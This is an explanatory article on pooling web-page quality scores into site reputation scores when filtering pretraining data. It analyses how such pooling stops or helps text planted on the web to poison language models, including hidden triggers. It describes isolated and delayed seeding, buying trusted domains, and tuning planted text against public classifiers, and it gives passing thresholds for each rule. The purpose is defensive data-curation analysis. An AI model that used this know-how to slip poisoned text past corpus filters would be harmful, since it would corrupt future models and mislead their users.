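# Scoring web pages by the quality of their site: pooling page scores into domain reputation for pretraining data

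## Page scores, site scores and planted text

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text, most of them from the public web. Much of the web makes poor training material, so the people who build a training set, or corpus, use a program to score every page for quality and discard the pages that score low. They can also pool the scores of all the pages on a website into a single reputation score for the site, which then raises or lowers each page's chance of being kept.

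Some people plant text on the web in the hope that future models will learn from it, such as a false claim about a product or a phrase that makes a model misbehave. Pooling page scores by site changes their chances of success, but it is not obvious whether it raises or lowers them. The effect depends largely on the quality score, which measures how closely a page resembles some chosen reference text, not whether the page is true or why someone wrote it.

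### How builders filter a web corpus

Collection begins with a crawler, a program that fetches pages and follows their links to others. Most open corpora start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put that archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. Extraction software then reduces each page to plain text by removing code, menus and other clutter. Pages are scored only after hand-written rules have been applied.

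*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, gives the document counts for each stage of filtering. The team's rules cut 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.8 billion by removing addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. A quality classifier, a small model that separates text like a chosen reference set from ordinary web text, then scored each remaining document. The team sorted the documents into 24 topics and split each topic into twenty tiers by score so that they could draw more heavily on the upper tiers.

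In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, removing near-copies reduced the English web data from 100.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to 47.0 trillion, and rule-based filters reduced it to 14.9 trillion. A cut by classifier score then removed more than half of what remained, leaving 6.7 trillion. Reflection gave mathematics, code and science pages their own filters because the rules are crude. It found that a standard set would have discarded 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in the pages it wanted to keep from those subjects.

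Albalak and colleagues divide every such step into a function that scores a document and a mechanism that turns the score into a decision. For page scores, the mechanism is usually a cut-off, which can be a fixed value or a percentile. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) uses a fixed value of 3 on a scale of 0 to 5. The best-known classifier, from the data-selection benchmark *DataComp-LM* (2024), is typically used to keep the top tenth of pages.

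### Two ways to score a page

That classifier runs on fastText, a text-sorting tool built for speed and described in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016). fastText stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every word. To classify a page, it averages the vectors of all the words on it and turns the average into a probability for each class. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) lays out this calculation step by step. With only two classes, reference-like and ordinary, each word in effect has one number, positive if the word is typical of the reference text and negative if it is typical of the rest. If the average of those numbers over the page is *a*, the page score is 1/(1 + e^(−a)).

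In an invented example, the words in "because light bends there" have the numbers 3, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, which average 1.5 and give a score of 0.82. The words in "buy cheap light online" have −3, −2, 1 and −4, which average −2 and give a score of 0.12. A cut-off at 0.5 keeps the first text and drops the second. If "stops" has the same number as "bends", replacing "bends" with "stops" makes the first text false but leaves its score at 0.82. Shuffling the words would not change the score either, although fastText can recover some of the word order by counting short runs of neighbouring words as extra features.

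The scores depend on the reference text the builder chooses. *DataComp-LM* used OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, together with questions and their top-voted answers from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. It used random web pages as examples of ordinary text. A dry but accurate legal notice resembles neither reference collection, so it would probably score poorly.

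A perplexity filter scores a web page by how well a language model predicts its text. *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) used a simple model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the four before it. If the model gives the N words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). Four words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 multiply to 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick among four equally likely words. A string of keywords with probabilities 1/10, 1/100, 1/100 and 1/1,000 has a perplexity of 100. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable and, with a model trained on Wikipedia, more like Wikipedia.

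Wenzek and colleagues split the pages of each language into three equal parts by perplexity. News and other well-written text ended up in the best third, and keyword lists scored badly. But blog comments and specialist forums also landed in the worst third because their vocabulary was far from Wikipedia's, so the team chose not to delete any pages based on the score. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, also point out that repetitive junk can be easy to predict and so pass for valid text. The version of the filter they describe drops the pages farthest from the median perplexity in either direction.

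### Resemblance is what the scores measure

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) derives the score that an ideal classifier of this kind would give a page x. The score is p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)), where p_ref is the page's probability among reference texts and p_web is its probability among ordinary web pages. This ranks pages by the ratio of the two probabilities. A page can therefore score well because it is like the reference set or because it is unlike the ordinary web, and the score does not distinguish the two cases. The paper concludes that the classifiers capture something close to similarity of style or subject.

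The scores are still useful for making models more capable. In experiments, small models trained on higher-scoring slices of the web generally did better on a benchmark of school science questions. In a later version of the work, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, training on the selected web pages could beat training on the reference set. But the filter is poorly suited to catching planted text, because a fluent, patient explanation of something false has every feature that the classifier scores highly.

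### Host, domain and site

A host is a full web name, such as blog.example.com. A domain is the registered name above it, example.com, which may have many hosts beneath it. (Machine-learning papers also use "domain" to mean a subject area, as the Beam report does throughout.) A site is whichever of the two the builder pools page scores over. The choice matters most on platforms that give every customer a host under one shared domain. Pooling by domain there gives thousands of unrelated customers the same score, while pooling by host gives each customer a separate score, often based on two or three pages.

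A site score is one number that summarises the scores of the site's pages. For example, a small museum's site might have ten pages. Four are long articles on local history, with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. The other six cover practical details such as opening hours and tickets, and score 0.45, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The cut-off for a page is 0.5.

| The museum's site | Mean | Median | Share of pages above 0.5 |
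|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages as described | 0.60 | 0.45 | 40% |
| The six weaker pages all fall to 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 40% |
| The original ten, plus one junk page scoring 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 36% |

With the same cut-off of 0.5 for the site, the museum passes on its mean and fails on its median. The share of pages above the threshold ignores how far each score is from it, so it stays at 40 per cent even when the six weaker pages' scores fall sharply. The median ignores the junk page. This protects an honest site from one bad page, but a single planted page will not affect the median either. For this reason, *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, keeps the summaries separate. It uses a host's median score to compare hosts on how well other sites link to them, and the host's share of good pages to decide how many more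 pages to fetch from it.

### Why a builder would pool

One reason is that page scores are noisy. Reflection tested two widely used classifiers, those of *DataComp-LM* and *The FineWeb Datasets*, on a small set of deliberately tricky pages that people had labelled good or bad. They had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.52, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, and 0.5 is chance. On a natural sample of the web, labelled by an AI judge, they scored 0.60 and 0.66. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.95 on that sample, but it had an advantage because it was trained on the same judge's labels. The FineWeb classifier also scores educational value in particular, so some of its apparent errors reflect a different aim. Even so, one score near the cut-off is weak evidence about a page.

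Averaging page scores over a site cancels errors that vary randomly from page to page, but not errors that the classifier repeats on every page. Ostendorff found a large repeated error in the *DataComp-LM* classifier, which was trained on English text. Its median score was 0.29 for non-English hosts and 0.0005 for English hosts.

Another reason is the computing time needed to score every page. The FineWeb team used 6,000 hours on high-end GPUs to score 15 trillion tokens. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) used about 2,300 GPU hours to score 322 million documents with a heavier model. At that rate, scoring the 97 billion documents that Reflection had left after removing exact copies would take nearly 700,000 GPU hours. Seo and colleagues needed 216 GPU hours to compute perplexity for only 6 billion tokens. Computing time matters less for fastText, which is fast enough to run on every page. Ostendorff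 applies the argument more to crawling than to scoring. His simulated crawler scores about three pages per host to decide whether to fetch the rest.

The last reason is that a site usually has editors, whose habits show on all its pages. Ostendorff's measurements partly support this, since roughly half of the variation in page scores is between hosts. The reasoning is weaker for sites where anyone can post and fails when a site changes hands, and these are also the sites where planting text is easiest.

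### What a builder can do with a site score

The crudest way to use a site score is to keep or drop the whole site. Blocklists already do this, but their entries are based on a judgement about the site instead of pooled page scores. Apart from blocklists, according to Ostendorff, the filters in production pipelines use almost only the text of each page. For the museum, a rule based on the mean would keep every page, including the one that scored 0.25, while a rule based on the median would drop the whole site, including four good articles.

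A builder can instead keep the site and change how often its pages appear in training. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that gives each type of source, such as books, news or web crawl, a sampling weight that sets its share of the training mix. Reflection does something similar with page scores, keeping the top nine of twenty tiers and repeating the best documents about twice. A builder could also set such weights site by site.

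The third use is to blend the site and page scores. The builder picks a smoothing weight L between 0 and 1, and the blended score is L times the site score plus (1 − L) times the page score. With L at 0.5 and the museum's mean of 0.60, a page that scored 0.44 rises to 0.52 and is kept, while an article at 0.90 falls to 0.75 and is still kept. The blend uses only the page score when L = 0 and only the site score when L = 1, in which case the builder keeps or drops the whole site.

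### Isolated and delayed seeding

A seeded page is a page, or text on a page, that someone plants so that it enters training data and shapes a model. The planter need not own the page. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studies text that an attacker posts in the public comment sections of other people's sites. The filters in its simulation, from rules to quality classifier, judged whole documents, so planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, shared the score of the article they appeared under. A page score therefore already pools the paragraphs on a page, much as a site score pools the pages on a site. Removing most of the seeded pages may not be enough, because earlier work cited in the paper found that it takes only about 250 documents to install a hidden trigger in a model.

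In isolated seeding, one or a few pages on a site are seeded and the rest are ordinary. Planted comments are the clearest example. In delayed seeding, a site publishes ordinary pages until it has a good score and then adds seeded ones. Graf and colleagues mention attackers who buy web addresses already listed in published datasets, which gives them an existing record without the wait.

Pooling changes the outcome only when a page and its site fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. Suppose a well-written seeded page scores 0.80 on a neglected forum whose mean is 0.10. With L at 0.5, the blended score is 0.45, so pooling removes a page that its own score would have let through. The reverse happens if a clumsier seeded page, scoring 0.44, is on the museum's site. An isolated seeder can't change a site's average, though a careful one will look for a site with a good average. A delayed seeder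 writes the pages that determine the average in advance. This raises the question of which kind of seeding pooling helps a builder stop, and which it helps get through.

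## What the statistics of pooling predict

A builder who pools page scores has to choose how far to trust a site's average and how far to move each page's score towards it. Statisticians worked out how to make such choices long before anyone filtered a web corpus, on problems such as predicting a baseball player's season from his first few weeks. Their method starts from a model of how scores arise, which lets a builder predict which seeded pages pooling will stop and which it will help.

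### A model of page scores

Treat the score of a page as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + site effect + page effect + error

The overall mean is the average quality of pages across the whole web. The site effect is how far the site's typical page is above or below that mean, and the page effect is how far this page is above or below the site's typical page. These three parts add up to the page's true quality. The error is the classifier's score minus the true quality. Suppose the overall mean is 0.40, a site's typical page is 0.30 better, one of its pages is 0.05 worse than typical, and the classifier scores that page 0.10 too low. The page's true quality is 0.65 but its score is 0.55, so a cut-off at 0.60 wrongly removes it.

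In the model, site effects, page effects and errors are all random. They average out to zero and are unrelated to each other. Each has a variance, the usual measure of spread, written here as V_site, V_page and V_err. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of all the variation in scores that lies between sites:

ICC = V_site / (V_site + V_page + V_err)

The builder has to choose what "true quality" means. Ostendorff uses "quality" to mean a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, and treats even that as a proxy for models' benchmark performance. If the builder wants only pages that resemble the reference set, the score measures this directly, so there is almost no error to remove and no statistical reason to pool. Error arises when the builder wants something the classifier measures badly, such as usefulness or accuracy.

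### How far to trust a site's average

A site's average score is the overall mean, plus the site effect, plus the average of its page effects and errors. If the builder has scored n pages, averaging divides the variance of that last part by n, leaving (V_page + V_err)/n. The best estimate of the site's real level starts from the overall mean and moves towards the site's average by a fraction equal to the real variance divided by the real variance plus the noise:

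site weight = V_site / (V_site + (V_page + V_err)/n)

Dividing top and bottom by the total variance and multiplying both by n gives

site weight = n·ICC / (1 + (n − 1)·ICC)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists devised to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes as it gets longer. With an ICC of 0.5 and five pages, the weight is 2.5/3, or 0.83. One page gives 0.50, three 0.75, twenty 0.95 and a hundred 0.99. Ostendorff, whose crawl sample had about five documents per host and measured ICCs of around 0.5, also uses the formula to calculate a ceiling on correlation. The square root of 0.83 is about 0.9, so no information a crawler has about a host, however good, can correlate with the host's measured average at more than about 0.9.

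The formula can be rewritten as n/(n + k), where k is (1 − ICC)/ICC, so it has the same effect as adding k imaginary pages of average quality to every site. At an ICC of 0.5, k is one page. If the web averages 0.40, a host with two pages averaging 0.80 then gets a site score of 0.67, and a host with a hundred such pages gets 0.796.

This adjustment matters for seeding because new hosts are easy to create. If the builder uses the plain average, a host with a single page has a site score equal to that page's score, so blending the two changes nothing. Someone could then escape pooling altogether by putting each seeded page on its own host. Including the imaginary page pulls the lone page's score towards the web's average, but it does the same to pages on small honest hosts.

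### How far to move each page

Now suppose the builder knows the site's real level, call it m, and has to estimate the quality of one page on it. The blended score is L·m + (1 − L)·score. The score is m plus the page effect plus the error, and the quality is m plus the page effect, so the blended score misses the quality by

(1 − L)·error − L·(page effect)

A large L removes most of the classifier's error but also flattens the real differences between the site's pages. Because page effects and errors are unrelated, the average squared miss is (1 − L)²·V_err + L²·V_page. Setting the slope of that expression to zero gives the value of L that makes it smallest:

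L = V_err / (V_err + V_page)

Suppose the real quality of a site's pages has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the classifier's error has a standard deviation of about 0.153. The variances are then 0.0100 and 0.0233, so the best L, the weight on the site's average, is 0.7. Blending at that weight cuts the mean squared error from 0.0233 to 0.0070. The best L would be 0 if the classifier were perfect and 1 if a site's pages were all equally good.

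A builder who has only n scores and does not know m first moves the site's average towards the overall mean by the Spearman-Brown weight, then uses the result in place of m when applying the second weight. If all the parts follow bell curves, this two-step estimate is the best single estimate from all the site's scores. With an ICC of 0.5, an L of 0.7 and a web average of 0.40, the only page on a host needs a score of about 0.71 for its estimate to clear a cut-off of 0.60.

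The ICC is the wrong smoothing weight because it adds V_page and V_err together in its denominator, while the best L depends on how that sum divides between them. If V_site is 0.0333, V_page is 0.0100 and V_err is 0.0233, the ICC is 0.5 and the best L is 0.7. If V_page and V_err are swapped, so that pages differ a lot and the classifier is fairly accurate, the ICC is still 0.5 but the best L is 0.3. Even precise measurements of how similar a site's scores are therefore can't determine the best L.

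To separate them, the builder needs a second rating of the same pages, either from people or from another classifier whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Rerunning the first classifier doesn't help, because it returns the same scores. Within a site, the scores of two classifiers with unrelated errors vary together only because the pages really differ, so their covariance (how much they rise and fall together) estimates V_page. But two classifiers trained on similar reference text probably share many errors. The builder would then mistake those shared errors for real differences between pages and set L too low.

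The model has no separate term for errors a classifier repeats across a whole site, such as the language bias Ostendorff found. These errors become part of the site effect, raise the ICC, and make the site's average look more reliable than it is.

### What shrinkage does to the exceptions

Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls scattered estimates towards a common value. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when someone estimates three or more quantities at once from noisy measurements, shrinking them all gives a smaller total squared error on average than taking each measurement at face value, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Taking the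 early averages at face value gave a total squared error of 17.56, on a scale chosen to equalise the noise. Shrinking them about 79 per cent of the way to the group's average reduced the error to 5.01 and gave a closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

Their weight has the same form as L, which is error variance divided by the sum of error variance and real variance. It varies from case to case when some measurements are noisier than others. In data on toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities of El Salvador, one city's rate was 29 per cent above what its age profile implied, but that figure was very uncertain, and shrinkage reduced it to under 4 per cent. Another city's rate was 21 per cent above, a much more certain figure, and shrinkage reduced it only to 19. A builder could vary the weight by page in the same way. A fastText score for forty words averages very few word values, so the site's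 score should get more weight there than it does for a page of four thousand words.

Stein's guarantee applies to the total expected squared error across the group, so the estimate for any one member can still get worse. Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was known to be exceptional. He had batted .400 in the early weeks, shrinkage predicted .290, and he finished on .346, so the adjusted forecast was slightly worse than the raw one. Efron and Morris found that, in the worst case, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for a single member by about k/4, where k is the size of the group, or about 4.5 for 18 players.

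A seeded page on a good site is the same kind of exception in the other direction. If the page's real quality is d below its site's level, the blended score overstates that quality by L·d on average. A more accurate classifier does not reduce the overstatement unless the builder lowers L to match.

Efron and Morris proposed limiting how far shrinkage may move any one estimate. With a limit of about 0.68 standard deviations, the largest expected error for a single player fell from 4.60 to 1.52 (it is 1 without shrinkage), and the method kept 80 per cent of its overall advantage. Clemente's forecast became .351. The equivalent for a web corpus would be a cap on the adjustment, say 0.15 in either direction.

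The other classic case comes from the United States Census Bureau, which had to estimate income per head for thousands of small towns so that the federal government could share out revenue. Fay (2024) recalls in *The Area-Level Model* that any place with fewer than 500 people had been given its county's figure, which is smoothing with L at one. In 1979 he and Roger Herriot published a method that instead predicted each town's income from its house values and tax returns, then moved the prediction towards the town's own survey figure by a weight that depended on how noisy the survey was. The Bureau adopted the method and extended it to places of 500 to 999 people, where it replaced raw survey figures.

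Their method pulls each town's estimate towards the value typical of similar towns. A page could likewise be compared with the site's other pages of the same type and length, so that a contact page does not lower the score of a long article. The drawback for seeding is that the builder would have less data on each group, since a site with two hundred pages might have only six of any one type.

### Dilution works in both directions

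Suppose the cut-off is 0.60 and L is 0.7, a strong but defensible weight if the classifier is as noisy as in the example above. A site has 100 ordinary pages that all score 0.80, and someone adds a seeded page that scores 0.30, which would fail on its own. The new page lowers the site's mean only slightly, from 0.80 to 80.3/101, or 0.795. The seeded page's blended score is therefore 0.7 × 0.795 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.65, and it passes.

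The opposite happens on the neglected forum. With these settings, a well-written seeded page that scores 0.90 on a site averaging 0.20 gets a blended score of 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.41 and fails.

Pooling raises a clumsy page's low score when its neighbours are good, which helps the seeder, and lowers a fluent page's high score when its neighbours are bad, which helps the builder. People may call either effect "dilution", so the word is a poor guide to whether pooling is safe.

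The lowest page score that passes is (0.60 − L × site mean)/(1 − L). The table gives this score for three values of the smoothing weight L.

| Site mean | L = 0.3 | L = 0.5 | L = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.00 | no page passes |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.80 | no page passes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.30 | every page passes |

At L = 0.7, every page passes if its site averages above 0.86, even a page that scores zero, and no page passes if its site averages below 0.43, even one that scores a perfect 1. Page scores matter only for sites in between. At L = 0.3, page scores matter for every site, and the site's average changes the score a page needs by at most a moderate amount.

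A third combination, a fluent seeded page on a good site, is probably the most worrying. If the page scores 0.90 and the site averages 0.80, the blended score is 0.83, and the page passes with or without pooling, whatever the smoothing weight. Classifiers reward fluent writing, so anyone who seeds carefully written text on a decent site can expect the same result. The clumsy page at 0.30 better represents seeded text that must look odd to work, such as a string of unusual tokens meant to act as a trigger.

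### Spending a good record

In delayed seeding, a site publishes good pages first and seeded pages later. Suppose the site with 100 pages at 0.80 starts to publish seeded pages at 0.30, and the builder scores the whole site at the end. The seeded pages reach the passing score of 0.60 as long as the site's mean is at least 0.729, because 0.7 × 0.729 + 0.3 × 0.30 is 0.60. With sixteen seeded pages the mean is 0.731 and they all pass, but with seventeen it falls to 0.727 and they all fail.

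The number of seeded pages a site can carry rises in proportion to the number of ordinary pages that came before them. After 1,000 ordinary pages, the site can carry 166 seeded ones. The number also rises steeply as the seeded pages' scores increase. If they score 0.50, 100 ordinary pages are enough for about 110 of them.

One answer is to score a site only on its recent pages. If the site score is the mean of the last 50 pages, seven seeded pages at 0.30 pass, but an eighth makes them all fail, however long the site has been publishing. This limits how many seeded pages an old site can get through in a sudden burst, but it does less against a site that spreads them out. A site that repeatedly publishes 43 ordinary pages and then seven seeded ones always has exactly seven seeded pages among its last 50, and all of them pass. In the long run, one page in seven can be seeded, the same rate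 the all-time mean allows.

Researchers who study trust between networked computers call this problem the on-off attack. In the wireless sensor networks they study, each device rates its neighbours by whether they pass messages on properly. A captured device can alternate between good and bad behaviour so that its rating never falls far enough to exclude it. Sun, Han and colleagues (2006), in *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks*, catalogued attacks on such ratings and tested defences in simulation. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* proposes a penalty based on each device's history of misbehaviour, so that a device that has misbehaved before has less room to do it again.

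In a corpus, the simplest version of that penalty is to count low scores more heavily than high ones in the site's average. If every page below the cut-off counts double, the site with 100 ordinary pages can carry eight seeded pages at 0.30 instead of sixteen. This also lowers the averages of honest sites, because nearly all have a few thin pages that score badly. *Trust management for defending on-off attacks* (Chae, DiPippo and Sun, 2015) addresses a similar problem in networks, where a device may drop messages because of a passing fault. Its scheme lets devices regain trust and is meant to distinguish temporary errors from disguised misbehaviour. Fang, Zhang and Yang use a time window and analyse the trend in each device's rating for much the same purpose.

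These schemes all rate misbehaviour that is visible, such as a device dropping a message, so they only have to count it. A corpus builder lacks this advantage because a page score measures what the text is like, so a well-written seeded page counts in the site's favour.

### Forgetting old scores

A sliding window gives the last 50 pages full weight and the 51st none. *The Beta Reputation System*, by Jøsang and Ismail (2002), describes a smoother way to let the past fade. They designed it for online marketplaces, where buyers rate sellers after each sale. A seller's record consists of two running totals, r for good ratings and s for bad ones, and the estimated chance that the next sale goes well is

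(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With seven good ratings and one bad, this is 8/10. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the record so far. The extra 1 and 2 are equivalent to starting every seller with one good and one bad rating.

The formula also accepts fractional ratings, so it works for page scores. A page scoring 0.80 adds 0.8 to r and 0.2 to s. The result is the site's average shrunk towards 0.5, with a weight of n/(n + 2) on the site's average, which is equivalent to adding two imaginary pages that score 0.5. This is the Spearman-Brown weight for an ICC of one third, so using the beta system for a corpus implicitly assumes that ICC. At a measured ICC of about a half, one imaginary page is enough, and it should have the web's average score instead of 0.5.

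Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, a number λ between 0 and 1, so that the system can follow a seller whose conduct changes. Each time a new rating arrives, the system multiplies both running totals by λ before adding the new rating. All ratings count equally when λ = 1, and only the latest counts when λ = 0. Their example is a seller with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones, scored on a scale from −1 to 1. With λ = 1, the score climbs to 0.93 and returns to zero only after all 25 bad ratings. With λ = 0.9, their formulas give a peak of 0.82 and a negative score after the seventh bad rating.

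Fast forgetting limits the highest possible rating to 1/(3 − 2λ), which is 0.83 at λ = 0.9 and one third at λ = 0. It also makes a site's score noisier, because the score rests on fewer pages. The weights of all past pages add up to 1/(1 − λ), so a λ of 0.98 gives a memory of roughly 50 pages. In the running example, a simple weighted mean with this λ allows six seeded pages at 0.30, while the 50-page window allowed seven.

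The marketplace literature also describes a case that amounts to delayed seeding. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned partly by praising each other and partly through honest sales, and the buyer became suspicious only just before paying. The paper concludes that a reputation is an asset its owner can cash in. It also notes that a seller with a bad record can start again under a new name. A seeder whose domain has lost its standing can do the same for the price of a new domain, and then only the imaginary average page in the site score counts against the new domain.

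They let the weight of a rating depend on the value of the sale, so that nobody can build a record out of trivial transactions. A corpus builder could similarly weight pages by length, or count near-copies once, so that nobody can build a site score from hundreds of thin pages. They also discount ratings from people with poor ratings of their own. This has no counterpart in a corpus, where one classifier rates every page and the site itself writes the pages being rated.

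### Why long records lose their hold

Economists have studied the same situation as a game. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that when others see conduct only through noisy signals, nobody can permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that is against their own interest.

The paper considers a long-lived player who meets a succession of short-lived ones, as a firm meets its customers. In its example, the firm earns 2 from a trusting customer if it behaves well and 3 if it cheats. If it cheats and the customer doesn't trust it, it earns 1. Customers never see how the firm behaved, only a public signal that is more often good when it behaved well. They also know that some firms are committed to always behaving well, so an ordinary firm gains by acting like a committed one, for a while.

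Cripps and colleagues show that as a firm's record grows, customers' beliefs settle down, so that any new signal changes them by an arbitrarily small amount. Suppose a bad signal is four times as likely from a cheat as from a committed firm. After one bad signal, a customer who was 50 per cent sure the firm was committed drops to 20 per cent, while a customer who was 99.9 per cent sure drops only to 99.6. Cheating once now barely hurts the firm's reputation, so it cheats now and then. But the small lapses add up, and customers eventually learn what kind of firm it is.

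An all-time site mean has the first half of this property, since the hundred-and-first page moves it by less than a hundredth. It has the second half only if page scores meet an assumption of the proof, that with enough observations customers could identify any fixed pattern of conduct from how often each signal appears. They meet it when seeded text is clumsy, because such text scores lower than the site's ordinary pages and drags the mean down as it accumulates. If seeded pages score just like ordinary ones, the distribution of scores is the same whether or not the site seeds text, and a builder learns nothing about the site's conduct even from a million scores.

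Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about a player's type, such as a small chance in each period that the type has changed. A website can change type when its domain expires and somebody else buys it. Forgetting factors and recent windows are crude ways to maintain that uncertainty. Resetting the site score whenever a domain changes owner would be more exact, but it would require ownership records, which the page text doesn't provide.

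### Rules for combining the two scores

The table compares the blend with other ways to use a site score. Every rule uses a cut-off of 0.60, and those that blend use L = 0.7. The second column covers isolated seeding with a clumsy page, and the third gives the number of clumsy pages a delayed seeder can get through. The last two columns cover honest pages that score 0.90 on sites with poor or middling averages.

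| Rule | One seeded page at 0.30 on a site at 0.80 | Seeded pages at 0.30 that pass after 100 at 0.80 | Good page (0.90) on a site at 0.20 | Good page (0.90) on a site at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page score only | dropped | none | kept | kept |
| Blend with all-time mean | kept | up to 16 | dropped | kept |
| Whole-site cut-off on the mean | kept | up to 66 | dropped | dropped |
| Page score and site score must both pass | dropped | none | dropped | dropped |
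| Blend may lower a page score but never raise it | dropped | none | dropped | kept |
| Blend with mean of last 50 pages | kept | up to 7 | dropped | kept |
| Blend that moves a score by 0.15 at most | dropped | none | kept | kept |

The whole-site cut-off does worst against delayed seeding. It keeps up to 66 seeded pages, but at the 67th it throws out the site's 100 good pages along with the seeded ones. Seeders can also spread their pages over several sites. About 250 documents are enough to plant a hidden trigger. To place that many on sites with 100 ordinary pages each, a seeder would need four sites under the whole-site cut-off, 16 under the blend, and 36 under the recent window.

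The fourth column covers both an honest page and a fluent seeded page that score 0.90 on the same poor site. Every rule in the table treats the two alike because their page and site scores are the same. A rule that drops the seeded page from a neglected forum therefore also drops a specialist's careful answer there. Requiring both scores to pass loses more good pages than the never-raise rule does, because it also removes the good page from the middling site.

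The recent window does help honest sites that have improved, which the table doesn't show. For example, a site might have 100 old pages scoring 0.20 and 50 new ones scoring 0.80 after a change of editor. Its all-time mean is 0.40, so each new page gets a blended score of 0.52 and fails. If the mean covers only the last 50 pages, each new page gets 0.80 and passes. But a seeder who buys a disreputable domain and cleans it up gets the same benefit.

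Forbidding the site score to raise a page's score is the most direct protection against clumsy text on good sites, but it gives up about half the benefit of pooling. Consider a site whose pages average 0.70, with the spreads that make L = 0.7 the right weight. If those spreads follow bell curves, about 84 per cent of the site's pages truly deserve to pass, but only 71 per cent score above the 0.60 threshold, because the classifier's error pushes many good pages below it. The never-raise rule keeps only that 71 per cent. The blend keeps 97 per cent, which is too many, but under the model it still makes the fewest mistakes page by page. Capping the adjustment at 0.15 keeps about 91 per cent.

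The choice depends on how the builder weighs losing decent pages from good sites against admitting seeded ones. Losing a decent page matters very little when there are billions of others, while a seeded page may do great harm or none, depending on what it was for. A builder who takes the threat seriously would probably accept the never-raise rule or a tight cap, and one who mainly wants more good text would not. Neither rule stops seeded text that is fluent enough to pass on its own score and appears on a site with a good record.

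### The assumption that seeding breaks

Both weights are optimal if the pages of a site are interchangeable. This means that before looking at the scores, the builder has no reason to expect any one page to differ from the others, and that the differences that turn up are random draws from the same source. This justifies using a hundred pages to judge the hundred-and-first. Ostendorff makes a similar assumption when he estimates how much good text Common Crawl has missed. He assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, and cautions that his results do not carry over to arbitrary hosts. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out the equivalent assumption in the beta model, which gives each party a fixed probability of behaving well.

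This is a fair approximation for ordinary pages. On a good site, a low-scoring page is more likely to be a decent page that the classifier misjudged than a bad one, so it makes sense for the blend to raise its score. For a seeded page, the low score may be the only accurate information the builder has. Someone chose to make that page different from its neighbours, and the site's average has no bearing on that choice.

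The error is also deliberate. A seeder can write twenty versions of a text, run a public classifier over them, and post the one with the highest score. If the text's real quality is 0.30 and the winning version scores 0.90, the error is +0.60. If the site's other pages are honest, L = 0.7 passes only 30 per cent of that error on to the blended score, which limits what a single page can gain. If the seeder has written every page in the same way, the site's average is inflated by 0.60 too, and pooling removes none of the error.

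The Spearman-Brown formula gives 100 pages a reliability of 0.99 because it treats them as 100 separate pieces of evidence whose errors cancel. If one person or language model wrote all the pages to score well on the classifier, their errors go in the same direction and do not cancel, so the 100 pages justify little more weight than a single page.

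## How alike the pages of one site are

How well a site's record predicts the score of its next page depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in page scores that lies between sites. Ostendorff measured it for ten classifiers and found values from 0.43 to 0.62, high enough that a few pages from an ordinary site help predict the scores of the rest. But a site's pages score alike partly because they share a language and subject, so a site score also reflects those.

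### How the study worked

Ostendorff picked 224 archive files at random from Common Crawl's crawl of February and March 2024, about 0.25 per cent of the total, and extracted the text of their pages. He kept only hosts with at least three pages, because you can't measure how much a host's pages differ from a single page. This left 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts, an average of between five and six per host.

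He scored every document with ten fastText classifiers. Six of them rate how useful a page is for pretraining: the *DataComp-LM* classifier, a fast copy of the FineWeb classifier, three that Nvidia built for its Nemotron-CC corpus, and one from IBM's GneissWeb corpus. The other four, also from GneissWeb, rate how strongly a page is about science, education, technology or medicine. For each classifier, he split the variance of the scores into variance between hosts and variance within them. His estimator subtracts the small differences that averages of five pages would show by chance even if all hosts were the same.

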